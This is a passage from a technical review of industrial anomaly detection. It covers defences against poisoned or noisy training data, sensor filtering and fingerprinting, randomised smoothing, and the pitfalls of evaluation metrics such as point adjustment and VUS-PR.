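A robust loss function reduces the influence of extreme training values. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on a detector for 200 household electricity meters. Each day the detector calculates a normally steady ratio between two kinds of average power use. It adds up the ratio's recent departures from a safe band and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold learned from two years of data.

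In one poisoning attack, the attacker falsified the readings of 20% to 70% of the meters for three months of the training period. In another, the attacker altered the stored departures directly. Both attacks widened the thresholds, so later attacks could escape detection.

The loss function determines how strongly an unusual value pulls on a threshold. With squared error, the pull grows in proportion to the error s, while Huber loss caps it. With Cauchy loss, β² ln(1 + (s/β)²), the pull weakens once the error exceeds the scale β. If β is 1, an error of 10 has a pull of 20 under squared error, 1 under Huber loss and about 0.2 under Cauchy loss.

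In comparisons by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, undetected attacks cost no more with Cauchy loss than with the alternatives. But without any poisoning, Cauchy loss produced a false alarm about every 45 days, while squared and absolute error produced at most one in a year. When the attacker had falsified meter readings during training, the thresholds widened under Cauchy loss too, so its false alarms came 104 to 115 days apart.

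Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not compare the loss functions at equal false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the loss function or just a tighter threshold prevented the damage. An engineer could also catch more attacks by tightening the ordinary threshold until it raised a false alarm every 45 days. The defence addresses only damage to the threshold, so it would not help a detector that scores attacks as less anomalous than normal data.

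### Separating what an autoencoder can rebuild

The robust deep autoencoder (RDA), which Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, introduced, splits the training data X into a part L that the autoencoder can reconstruct and a remainder S. It minimises

‖L − D(E(L))‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to X = L + S

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. The second term keeps most of S at zero, so only values that are costly to reconstruct should end up there. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2017) proposed a closely related robust autoencoder in the same year.

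Training alternates between the two parts.

1. Subtract the current S from the data and train the autoencoder on the result.
2. Subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction from the original data.
3. Set any difference smaller than λ to zero and move the others towards zero by λ. The result is the new S.

Suppose a tank sensor normally reads about 500 mm but records a spike of 800 mm, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 510 mm. If λ is 40 mm, the 290 mm difference exceeds it by 250 mm. That excess goes into S, and the autoencoder trains on 550 mm instead of 800 mm in the next round. An ordinary difference of 5 mm is below λ, so it becomes zero in S and the autoencoder still has to learn it.

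This version treats each value separately, which suits spikes, but an attack that changes many channels slightly might leave every difference below λ. The thesis *Robust Methods for Anomaly Detection with Applications to Cyber Data* describes a variant that groups the values in each row, so that RDA can set aside a whole unusual row. Grouping by column would suit a sensor that is faulty throughout the recording.

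RDA's performance depends heavily on λ. If λ is too low, S absorbs normal variation and the autoencoder learns very little. If it is too high, S stays empty and RDA becomes an ordinary autoencoder. Choosing the λ that gives the best F1 requires labelled anomalies, so a plant with only unlabelled data cannot tune it this way.

### Learning from suspected anomalies

Removal and weighting treat suspicious rows only as a nuisance. Latent outlier exposure, which Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, proposed, also uses them as examples of what normal data does not look like. It gives each row a hidden label y, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous, and minimises the sum over all rows of

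(1 − y) × normal loss + y × anomaly loss

The two losses have opposite effects. In one simple version, the network maps each row to a point. The normal loss is the squared distance d² of that point from a fixed centre, and the anomaly loss is 1/d². Training therefore moves the points for rows labelled normal towards the centre and the other points away from it.

The training data is unlabeled, so the method infers labels as it trains. For each batch of rows, it ranks the rows by normal loss minus anomaly loss, labels the top share α as anomalous, and then adjusts the network slightly. A softer version sets y to 0.5 for the suspected anomalies, so a wrong guess does less harm. Once deployed, the detector scores new readings with the normal loss alone, because future anomalies may not resemble those in the training data.

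The engineer has to choose α, the share of rows labelled as anomalies in every batch, regardless of its contents. With 10% contamination, a random batch of 100 rows typically contains between 7 and 13 anomalies, so a fixed quota of ten is roughly right. But a batch of 100 consecutive seconds from a plant would usually be all normal rows or all attack rows, and the quota would be badly wrong. Qiu and colleagues report consistent improvements on images, video and 30 tabular datasets, which is only indirect evidence for sensor streams.

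A plant with a few confirmed anomalies can use them as labelled training examples. *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina, 2023) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct normal data but to turn a known anomaly x, scaled between 0 and 1, into 1 − x. The known anomalies then have large reconstruction errors. In a test on handwritten digits, where 8 was normal and the training data included 100 labelled examples of four other digits, AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.991. AUROC also rose for the five digits absent from training, though by less than 0.02 for three of them.

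1 − x works well for black-and-white images but may suit sensors less. A sensor stuck in the middle of its range reads 0.5 after scaling, so 1 − x is also 0.5, and the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct that channel correctly.

### Pulling data towards a learned centre

Nkashama and colleagues modified the standard autoencoder so that its compressed codes, z, stay close to a centre c. Their version, DAE-LR, minimises

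‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

and learns c during training along with the rest of the network. The idea is that normal traffic will form a dense group around the centre and attacks will be more scattered. They also added the same term to DUAD, the detector that drops scattered clusters from its training data. The table shows F1 with clean training data and with 12% contamination.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
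|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.23 |
| DAE-LR | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.63 → 0.42 |
| DUAD | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.43 |
| DUAD with learned centre | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.44 |

The extra term prevented most of the plain autoencoder's performance loss on the two older datasets and about half of it on the newest. At 12% contamination, it helped DUAD noticeably only on NSL-KDD. Nkashama and colleagues used labelled attacks to set the thresholds, so a plant without labels might not get the same benefit.

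The reason for the improvement is less clear. Nkashama and colleagues argue that learning c works better than using the average of the codes, and a small synthetic example supports them. But for any given set of codes, their average is the value of c that minimises the loss. The two versions therefore have the same best solution, and any difference must come from how training approaches it. The average also includes the attacks' codes, so the loss does not distinguish them from normal data. The extra term may help mainly by restricting what the autoencoder can represent.

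### Nine methods on maintenance data

*Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these defences on the server dataset SMD and three other public datasets. Scania has 76,000 records from trucks, some with failures of the air pressure system. CBM simulates gradual wear in a ship's propulsion system, and FEMTO records the vibration of 17 bearings that ran until they failed.

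Three of the nine methods had no special defence: a plain autoencoder, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. WIRACAD, SRR and USDR all used the same simple autoencoder, so differences between their results mostly reflect their defences. The other three were RDA and two versions of READ, which uses reinforcement learning to choose training rows. One version had no labels, and the other had labels for 5% of the clean training data.

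The table gives AUPRC for the first three datasets. FEMTO has no record of true wear, so Donné and colleagues measured how steadily the anomaly score rose as a bearing aged. A value of 1 means the score never fell, and 0 means rises and falls cancelled out. The FEMTO column shows the average over three groups of bearings.

| Method | CBM | Scania | SMD | FEMTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
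| One-class SVM | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Isolation forest | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| WIRACAD | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| SRR | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| USDR | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| RDA | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| READ, no labels | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| READ, 5% labelled | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

No method performed best on every dataset. USDR was best on CBM, but on Scania its AUPRC was less than half that of the plain autoencoder. Donné and colleagues suggest that WIRACAD's gradual weights suit gradual wear, while SRR's outright removal suits distinct failures.

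They conclude that the refinement methods (WIRACAD, SRR and USDR) helped most on the time-series datasets, SMD and FEMTO. The evidence for FEMTO is reasonable, although the plain autoencoder beat all three methods on one of the three groups of bearings. On SMD, the best gain over the autoencoder was only 0.05, while the standard deviation between machines was about 0.2. SRR gained twice as much on Scania, which is not a time series. The plain autoencoder, WIRACAD and SRR all average 0.55 across CBM, Scania and SMD, although the paper's ranking chart places the autoencoder below all three refinement methods.

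Labelling 5% of the clean data helped only on Scania, where it raised READ's AUPRC from 0.07 to 0.62. On CBM and SMD, the version with labels did slightly worse. A few labels can evidently improve a failing method a great deal, but these results give no reason to expect a gain on every dataset.

Training with refinement took much longer. WIRACAD trains 12 autoencoders when it uses three folds and four rounds, and 50 when it uses five folds and ten rounds. On SMD, it took an average of 607 seconds on a laptop, compared with 42 seconds for the plain autoencoder and less than one second for the isolation forest. Ten minutes is no obstacle for a plant that retrains once a month, but it could be for a small device that has to retrain itself.

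This first protocol differs from normal use in two ways. Donné and colleagues trained the methods on all the inputs, including those used for evaluation, though without their labels, which is more like searching an existing archive for faults than detecting new ones. They also chose each method's settings using labels for the data not used for evaluation. A plant with those labels could delete the known anomalies, and a plant without them might choose much worse settings.

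### More contamination, or less normal data?

In a second protocol, Donné and colleagues tested the methods on data kept out of training and raised the contamination ratio in steps. The table shows how much each method's AUPRC changed from its result at the lowest ratio (1.7% for Scania and 4.5% for SMD).

| Method | Scania, 14.5% | Scania, 45.9% | SMD, 14.8% | SMD, 61.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −29% | −55% | −24% | −29% |
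| One-class SVM | −35% | −69% | −21% | −47% |
| Isolation forest | −3% | −14% | −15% | −50% |
| WIRACAD | −19% | −47% | −23% | −27% |
| SRR | −2% | +9% | −14% | −25% |
| USDR | −14% | −25% | −24% | −23% |
| RDA | −43% | −88% | −23% | −44% |
| READ, no labels | −2% | −40% | −9% | −32% |
| READ, 5% labelled | −23% | −51% | −18% | −50% |

SRR was the most stable method on Scania. On SMD, the refinement methods were only slightly more stable than the plain autoencoder. RDA lost more performance than the autoencoder at the highest contamination ratio on both datasets.

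Some of these losses may come from a shortage of normal data, because Donné and colleagues raised the contamination ratio by removing normal rows while keeping the same anomalies. They discarded about 98% of the normal rows to reach 45.9% on Scania and about 97% to reach 61.2% on SMD. Training on the same reduced set of normal rows without the anomalies would have separated the effect of having less normal data from the effect of contamination.

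Contamination affected some SMD machines much more than others, and Donné and colleagues examined whether the spread of the anomalies could explain the difference. For each machine, they divided the average distance between normal readings by the average distance between anomalies, so a low value means that the anomalies are widely spread. They then compared this value with how quickly the plain autoencoder's AUPRC fell as the contamination ratio rose.

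Damage tended to be greater when the anomalies were more dispersed (r = 0.40, p = 0.03), but dispersion accounted for only 16% of the variation in damage between machines. The calculation used 30 data points, although SMD has 28 machines. With 28 points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.035.

One possible explanation is that scattered anomalies broaden what the autoencoder learns as normal in many directions, whereas a tight cluster affects only one region. Another is that widely spread anomalies were easier to detect at the start, so the autoencoder's AUPRC had further to fall on those machines. The finding should not be extended to nearest-neighbour detectors, for which tight clusters should be more harmful because a few near-copies of an attack can make them miss it. The measure also ignores how far the anomalies are from normal data.

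## What can be done about noisy and failing sensors?

Contamination-resistant training protects a detector from contaminated training data, but not from sensors that fail after training. A plant can deal with bad live readings before they reach the detector, during training, or after the detector produces a score. Every remedy has a drawback, usually a delay or less sensitivity to short or subtle attacks.

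### Range and rate checks

The simplest checks need no machine learning. A range check rejects readings that the process cannot produce, and a rate check rejects changes that are too fast. If a tank has a floor area of 1.5 square metres and its inlet delivers at most 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the level can't rise by more than 0.46 mm a second. A jump from 500 to 800 mm within a second must therefore be an error or a falsified value.

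Noise limits how strict a rate check can be. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the error in the difference between two consecutive readings has a standard deviation of about 7 mm, and a limit of 0.46 mm would reject almost every reading. Comparing readings a minute apart works better, because the real level can then change by up to 28 mm while the standard deviation of the error stays at about 7 mm. Neither check catches false readings that rise no faster than the tank can fill.

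Someone also has to record each sensor's limits. *AI Agent-Driven Intelligent Catalog Framework* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a catalogue that stores each sensor's unit, sampling rate and expected range before any cleaning starts. The catalogue leaves a data column unassigned when the evidence about what the column measures is weak. It could help catch readings stored in the wrong unit, but engineers have to update the ranges whenever the process changes.

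### The Hampel filter

A spike can stay within the permitted range and still be wrong. The Hampel filter compares each reading x with its neighbours in time. It takes a window of readings centred on x, finds their median m, and flags x if

|x − m| > 3 × 1.4826 × (the median of all the distances |xⱼ − m| in the window)

The filter then replaces x with m. For example, seven readings from a tank, taken one second apart, might be 500, 502, 499, 800, 501, 503 and 500 mm. Their median is 501. The readings' distances from the median are 1, 1, 2, 299, 0, 2 and 1, and the median of those distances is 1, so the limit is 4.4 mm. The filter replaces 800 with 501.

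*An Interpretable Agent-Assisted Pipeline for Statistical Anomaly Detection* (Pires and Vasconcelos, 2026) compares this filter with two others for temperature sensors. One is a z-score filter, which uses the mean and standard deviation. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, a z-score filter could not flag the 800, or any other single spike in a window of seven readings, because the limit given earlier, (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, is only 2.27 for n = 7. The window would need at least 11 readings for a single spike to exceed the cutoff.

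The Hampel filter has to wait for the readings after x, which here takes three seconds. It also erases short attacks along with spikes. With a window of seven, a false level passes through only if it lasts at least four seconds, because it then makes up most of the window. A window of just over four minutes could erase the two-minute attacks in SWaT.

Engineers should not filter channels that rarely change. If a valve's recorded state is 0 for most of the window, the median distance is 0 and the filter deletes any brief opening of the valve, even a real one.

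Some of the information that repairing a signal removes is easy to keep. Pires and Vasconcelos's pipeline outputs a flag for every suspicious reading along with the repaired signal, so a detector that receives both can still respond to a burst of flags.

### Filling gaps and removing channels

Repeating the last known value works for gaps of a few seconds. If the tank described above fills at full speed during a ten-minute gap, the repeated value ends up about 280 mm too low. Drawing a straight line across the gap is more accurate, but it requires the first reading after the gap, so it suits archived data better than live data. Live software can estimate the level from another channel, such as the inlet flow, if that channel still works.

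A good estimate of missing sensor readings can also hide an attack. If an intruder blocks a sensor and the software fills the gap with plausible values, the detector receives normal-looking data. The risk is lower if the detector also receives a marker for each filled value and a separate alarm reports long gaps.

The plant must also process live data the same way as training data. In *A robust anomaly detector for imbalanced industrial internet of things data*, Riaz, Han and colleagues (2025) fill gaps using the most similar records, remove outliers and rescale the values, but they describe doing this only for the training data. If they did not also process the test data, it would still have gaps and be on a different scale. Their headline F1 of 95.8% is also higher than both the precision (93.6%) and the recall (94.7%), which is impossible unless the figures come from different tests.

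Some channels make detection worse, as with the turbine channel whose removal raised one detector's F1 by 0.20. Engineers can look for these channels by comparing two periods of normal operation and checking which baselines moved for no known reason. But a model can't detect an attack on a channel it no longer receives, so it is safer to keep a range check on any channel removed from its input.

### Training with noise and missing sensors

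A denoising autoencoder receives readings with artificial noise added and learns to reconstruct the originals. Suppose a single channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both are normally distributed. The best reconstruction is then 0.8 times the noisy reading. Once deployed, the autoencoder reconstructs an attack reading of 6 as 4.8, an error of 1.2, and an ordinary reading of 1 as 0.8, an error of 0.2. An autoencoder that had learned to copy its input would have no error on either reading, so training with noise can improve detection even when the sensor is clean.

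However, training a detector on artificially noisy data can make it miss more attack readings if the real sensor stays clean. In the earlier one-channel example, noise as large as the normal variation required raising the alarm limit from 3 to 4.24. With a clean sensor, the higher limit would catch only 11% of readings from an attack centred on 3, instead of 50%.

Simulated dropout prepares a model for failed sensors by hiding random channels during training, so that the model learns to rely on the others. (In neural networks, "dropout" usually means randomly switching off units inside the network.) If training hides each of SWaT's 51 channels with a probability of 10%, only about one row in 215 is complete, so the model rarely trains on data from a fully working plant. Leaving half the rows untouched would avoid this. Training should also sometimes hide all the sensors on one controller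 at once, as a power failure would.

A model that works well despite a missing sensor may not raise an alarm when an attacker disables one, so the plant still needs a separate alarm for missing data.

### Smoothing scores and waiting for persistence

Averaging the anomaly score over several seconds reduces the effect of random noise. If scores during normal operation are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a nine-second average has a standard deviation of one-third, so a threshold of three standard deviations drops from 3 to 1. An attack that raises the score by 2 exceeds the old threshold in only 16% of seconds, but it typically pushes the average above the new threshold after about five seconds and keeps it there. However, averaging can hide short anomalies. A one-second anomaly that raises the score by 5 would nearly always trigger the original detector, but it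 raises the average by only 0.56 and usually goes unnoticed.

Requiring several high scores in a row has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a sensor with noise as large as its normal variation caused about 2,900 false alarms a day. If the noise is independent from one second to the next, requiring two high scores in a row reduces this to about 100 a day, and requiring three reduces it to about three. This method does little for a stuck or drifting sensor, because its errors persist.

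A persistence rule delays every alarm and, as shown earlier, can miss short attacks when it requires an unbroken run of high scores. Requiring 20 high scores in the last 30 seconds, for example, allows some low scores in between. For a two-minute attack whose scores exceed the threshold in 80% of seconds, this raises the chance of an alarm from 2% to at least 97%.

### Resetting the threshold

When a sensor becomes permanently noisier, engineers can reset the threshold using recent scores, but this reduces sensitivity, as calculated earlier. The recent scores may also include an unnoticed attack. Suppose a plant resets its threshold each week so that 0.1% of that week's scores exceed it, which is 605 seconds at one score a second. The average SWaT attack lasts 1,561 seconds, so if an unnoticed attack of that length produces the week's highest scores, the new threshold falls among them. A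 similar attack the following week would go mostly undetected. Basing the threshold on the median and MAD of the scores would greatly reduce the effect, since the attack covers less than 0.3% of the week.

### Detectors that adapt while running

Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, go further and let the detector update itself in service. Their method maintains a running estimate μ of each channel's level. After each window of readings it calculates

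new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × window average

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the estimate moves. An autoencoder reconstructs the readings after subtracting μ. The method also keeps training the autoencoder, but only on readings that the detector considers normal.

On SWaT, the method raised a simple autoencoder's F1 from 0.765 to 0.784 and its AUPRC from 0.722 to 0.780. On WADI, AUPRC rose from 0.052 to 0.081, but random scores would get about 0.058. For several other datasets, Kim and colleagues chose individual machines or series because their normal behaviour had shifted, so the gains there are weak evidence of how the method would perform on more stable equipment. On credit card data with little shift, it barely helped.

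The running estimate μ can hide a slow fault from the autoencoder. If a reading drifts by r in each window, μ eventually trails it by a constant γr/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per window, the gap never exceeds 0.9 standard deviations. After 100 windows, the sensor is wrong by ten standard deviations, but the autoencoder still receives readings less than one standard deviation from μ.

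A sudden, lasting attack also becomes harder to detect over time, because the estimate adapts to it. The estimate uses every reading, including suspicious ones, because otherwise it could not follow a large but legitimate change. With γ = 0.9, it absorbs half of a sudden shift within seven windows. When the attack ends, normal readings look wrong in the opposite direction. A fixed limit on how far μ may move without an engineer's approval would expose both problems, but it would also create more work after real process changes.

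### Noise as a fingerprint

Noise can also be useful, because it can help to identify a sensor. According to *NoiSense* (2017), small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own noise pattern, which an attacker would find hard to imitate. *Noise matters* (Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur, 2018) combines this pattern with noise from the process itself, such as water sloshing in a tank, to detect falsified readings. A companion paper, *NoisePrint* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2018), describes a closely related design in detail.

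1. A mathematical model of the plant predicts each reading. A Kalman filter keeps the prediction up to date by combining it with the latest measurements.
2. Subtracting the prediction from the actual reading leaves a residual, which consists of sensor and process noise.
3. The software divides the residual into blocks of 120 readings, or two minutes of data, and calculates eight features for each block, including its standard deviation and how its energy is spread across frequencies.
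4. A support vector machine, trained on these features, decides whether the block came from the expected sensor.

*NoisePrint* reports 90% to 96% accuracy at identifying sensors on SWaT and WADI data, and *Noise matters* reports up to 98% on SWaT. The method also detected attacks that Ahmed and colleagues had designed to stay below the thresholds of two standard statistical detectors.

Even 98% accuracy could mean many false alarms. Each sensor produces 720 two-minute blocks a day, so if 2% of genuine blocks failed the test, 25 sensors would cause about 360 false alarms a day. A plant would probably have to wait several more minutes for several blocks in a row to fail before raising an alarm.

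The method also works only if the attacker's abilities are limited. *NoisePrint* excludes replay attacks, in which an intruder records genuine readings and plays them back, because the recording preserves the noise, and it assumes that an attacker cannot learn the noise and add it to false values. An intruder who can read the plant's network might well do both. There seems to have been no independent test of the method, and the published results come from one group's testbeds.

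Heavy filtering conflicts with fingerprinting because it alters the noise that fingerprinting relies on. Applying the nine-second average described above to the readings would cut independent noise to a third of its size and change its frequencies. A plant can avoid the conflict by storing the raw readings and filtering only a copy. The plant would also need to record a new fingerprint whenever a technician replaces a sensor.

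### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise deliberately when a classifier makes a decision. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the same input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every feature and the most common answer has a probability p above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes across all features, so moving 14 features by 0.05 each has a size of 0.19 and could not change this answer.

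*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to two language models that classify network connections from text descriptions. One version added noise only to features an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, and the other added it to every feature. The table shows certified accuracy for LLaMA3-8B at a noise level of σ = 0.25, meaning the share of connections for which the answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of size up to 0.05.

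| Dataset | Model trained without noise, noise on attacker-set features | Model trained with noise, noise on attacker-set features | Same noise-trained model, noise on every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 21% | 76% | 4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 33% | 82% | 33% |
| RT-IoT2022 | not reported | 4% | 5% |

Most of the drop from 76% to 4% occurred because the model had trained with noise on the attacker-set features only and was then tested with noise on every feature, so the drop is not strong evidence against adding noise to every feature. When Li trained another version with noise on every feature, the gap on CIC-IDS-2018 shrank to between 4 and 19 points across the tests. In a matched comparison, noise on a random set of features came within 2 points on average. Similarity between the noise in training and the noise in service evidently matters more than which features receive it.

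On RT-IoT2022, the only IoT dataset of the three, both versions failed at first. Certified accuracy rose to 76% when Li trained on four noisy copies of each example instead of two. The gain supports training with noise, though each test used fewer than 170 connections.

The guarantee covers only small changes in a single input, and the method can certify a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. For a detector with many sensors, even modest noise exceeds the guaranteed distance. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations in each of SWaT's 51 channels has a total size of about 0.71, while the largest radius Li's method could certify at σ = 0.25 was 0.46. The guarantee would not cover such noise, although the answer might not change. The method is also slow because it runs the model 220 times for each connection.

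### Is it a broken sensor or an attack?

It is often impossible to tell from the readings alone whether a sensor is faulty or under attack. One attack in *NoisePrint*, which Ahmed and colleagues call "failure-like", adds a constant to a tank's level reading, exactly as a biased sensor would. Because the tank appears to hold enough water, the controller keeps the pump running until the tank is empty and the pump burns out.

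*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, gives the rule of thumb that slow changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. The speed of a change is weak evidence in a plant, where loose wires and flat batteries also cause abrupt changes and a patient attacker can move a reading slowly.

Sensor faults are also far more common than attacks. Suppose a plant has 50 sensor faults a year and one attack every ten years, and that 20% of faults and 90% of attacks are abrupt. An abrupt change is still about 110 times as likely to be a fault as an attack. Operators who treated every abrupt change as an attack would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

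Evidence from outside the data stream is more useful. If the sensor's own display shows 500 mm while the controller receives 700 mm, something has changed the value on the way, perhaps an intruder or a wrong scaling setting. If the display also shows 700 mm but a dipstick shows 500 mm, the sensor is faulty or someone has physically tampered with it. Network logs and maintenance records can help narrow down the cause. The operator can act before knowing the cause, because in every case the controller should stop relying on that reading.

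### What official guidance asks of operators

The most specific current guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. This voluntary guidance recommends that operators log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore the system from a backup. It also recommends that staff learn to check the AI's output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and that operators know how often the system raises false alarms compared with real ones.

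The NSA's May 2025 guidance focuses on the data. It recommends tracking where data came from, using cryptographic hashes (short codes that reveal any later change to a file), and having anyone who revises a dataset digitally sign the new version. Before each training run, the software should check the signed database and stop if the check fails. These measures would reveal whether an intruder had edited the historian's archive after the data was signed, but not whether a reading was already false when the historian stored it, either from drift or because an attacker altered it on the network.

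NSA also recommends cleaning the data before every training run, including removing statistically unusual points. In a plant, someone who knows the process should review the deletions to avoid losing data from rare but legitimate operating states. Both documents recommend updating models with new data, which carries the retraining risks described earlier.

CISA also tells operators to set limits beyond which the plant returns to a system without AI. It doesn't suggest any values, so each operator has to decide, for instance, how many missing channels make a detector's output too unreliable to use.

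## How should robustness be tested?

How robust a detector looks depends partly on the scoring rule. Some common rules can hide a severe drop in performance, and others make a useless detector look good.

### When one hit counts as a whole attack

Many papers on time-series anomaly detection apply point adjustment before calculating F1. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator respond. But each falsely flagged reading still adds only one false positive, while one lucky hit during an attack can add hundreds of true positives.

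Suppose a recording has 100,000 readings, 12% of them in 20 attacks of 600 readings each, and a program raises alarms on a random 1% of readings. About 120 of its 1,000 alarms fall within attacks, so its precision is 12%, its recall is 1% and its F1 is about 0.02. Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if at least one is flagged, and the chance that the random alarms miss an attack entirely is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.24%. After adjustment, about 11,970 attack readings count as detected, against 880 false positives, and F1 rises to 0.96.

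The same thing happens on real data. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) assigned random anomaly scores to the readings in five datasets and compared the results with those of seven published detectors. On SWaT, the random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.969, while the best detector had 0.935. Without adjustment, the random scores had an F1 of 0.216, about what flagging every reading would give. Random scores also had the highest adjusted F1 on three of the other four datasets. The exception was the server dataset SMD, where anomalies last only 90 readings on average, so random scores are less likely to detect them by chance.

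Point adjustment can almost completely hide a loss of robustness. Suppose a detector with no false alarms flags 80% of the readings in each 600-reading attack, and sensor noise then reduces this to 1%, scattered across the attacks. Plain F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.02, but adjusted F1 falls only from 1 to 0.999.

The adjustment can also make noise look helpful. If a detector finds half of the attacks in the example and misses the rest entirely, its adjusted F1 is 0.67. Noise that triggers alarms on a random 0.5% of readings would cause at least one alarm during nearly all the missed attacks and raise adjusted F1 to 0.97.

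Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, PA%K, which counts the whole attack as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of it. They also recommend comparing every detector with an untrained neural network. On SWaT, an untrained network had a plain F1 of 0.789, and only two of the seven published detectors did better, one of them by 0.002. An untrained network outputs values close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input and is large whenever readings are far from average.

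In the noise experiments described earlier, most of the detectors that Zhevnenko and colleagues tested scored an F1 between 0.75 and 0.775 on clean SWaT data, whereas an untrained network can reach 0.79. The comparison favors the untrained network because Kim, Choi and colleagues chose thresholds using the test labels. Even so, it makes a steady score of 0.76 under noise less impressive.

### Event-level scores and VUS-PR

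An event-level score counts attacks instead of readings. Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, describe a composite F1 that combines the share of attacks detected at least once with the precision over individual readings. In the example above, the random program detects nearly every attack, but its precision is 12%, so its composite F1 is 0.21.

The composite score also corrects for the influence of SWaT's nine-hour attack. A detector that found only that attack, with no false alarms, would have a plain F1 of 0.74 but a composite F1 of about 0.05.

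*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate VUS-PR, the volume under the precision-recall surface.

1. Add a buffer of b readings before and after each anomaly. An alarm in the buffer earns partial credit, which falls from 1 next to the anomaly to about 0.71 at the buffer's outer edge.
2. Calculate precision and recall at every threshold. Multiply recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hit at least once.
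3. Find the area under the precision-recall curve.
4. Repeat for every buffer length from zero to a chosen maximum, and average the areas.

The buffer is useful because labels rarely mark the exact start of an attack, and many detectors respond slightly early or late.

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, introduced the TSB-AD benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets, partly in response to the problems with point adjustment. They compared ten measures on artificial examples, some of which appear in the table. VUS-ROC is like VUS-PR but uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision.

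| Detector output | Plain F1 | Adjusted F1 | Event-based F1 | Affiliation-F | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brief alarm during the anomaly | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Alarm only before the anomaly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Random scores | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

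Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR. Whether a brief alarm should score 0.17 or 1.00 depends on the use. An operator who responds to any alarm would prefer the event-based score, and an engineer who needs to know how long a fault lasted would prefer VUS-PR. If the system sounds an alarm only after several high scores in a row, the test should apply that rule before it counts events, so that the score doesn't include hits no operator would see.

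Paparrizos helped develop VUS-PR, so independent tests of it are valuable. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) checked how often detectors with no skill scored within 10% of the best of six real detectors. On the 250 series of the UCR archive, a single random run came this close on 11% of series under affiliation-F1, 4% under VUS-ROC and 2% under VUS-PR. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, the shares rose to 98%, 60% and 8%. VUS-PR did less well on the NAB collection, where the best of 41 attempts came this close on 25% of series. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI.

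VUS-PR also has weaknesses. Sylligardos and colleagues found that a detector that scored readings at random averaged 0.03 on TSB-AD with no buffer but 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 readings, so part of a detector's score may come from the buffer. Their alternative, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly by comparing the detector with chance, and gives the random detector 0.04. *DQE* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, reports that among the measures that penalise false alarms, VUS-PR was the most sensitive to the share of anomalies in the data.

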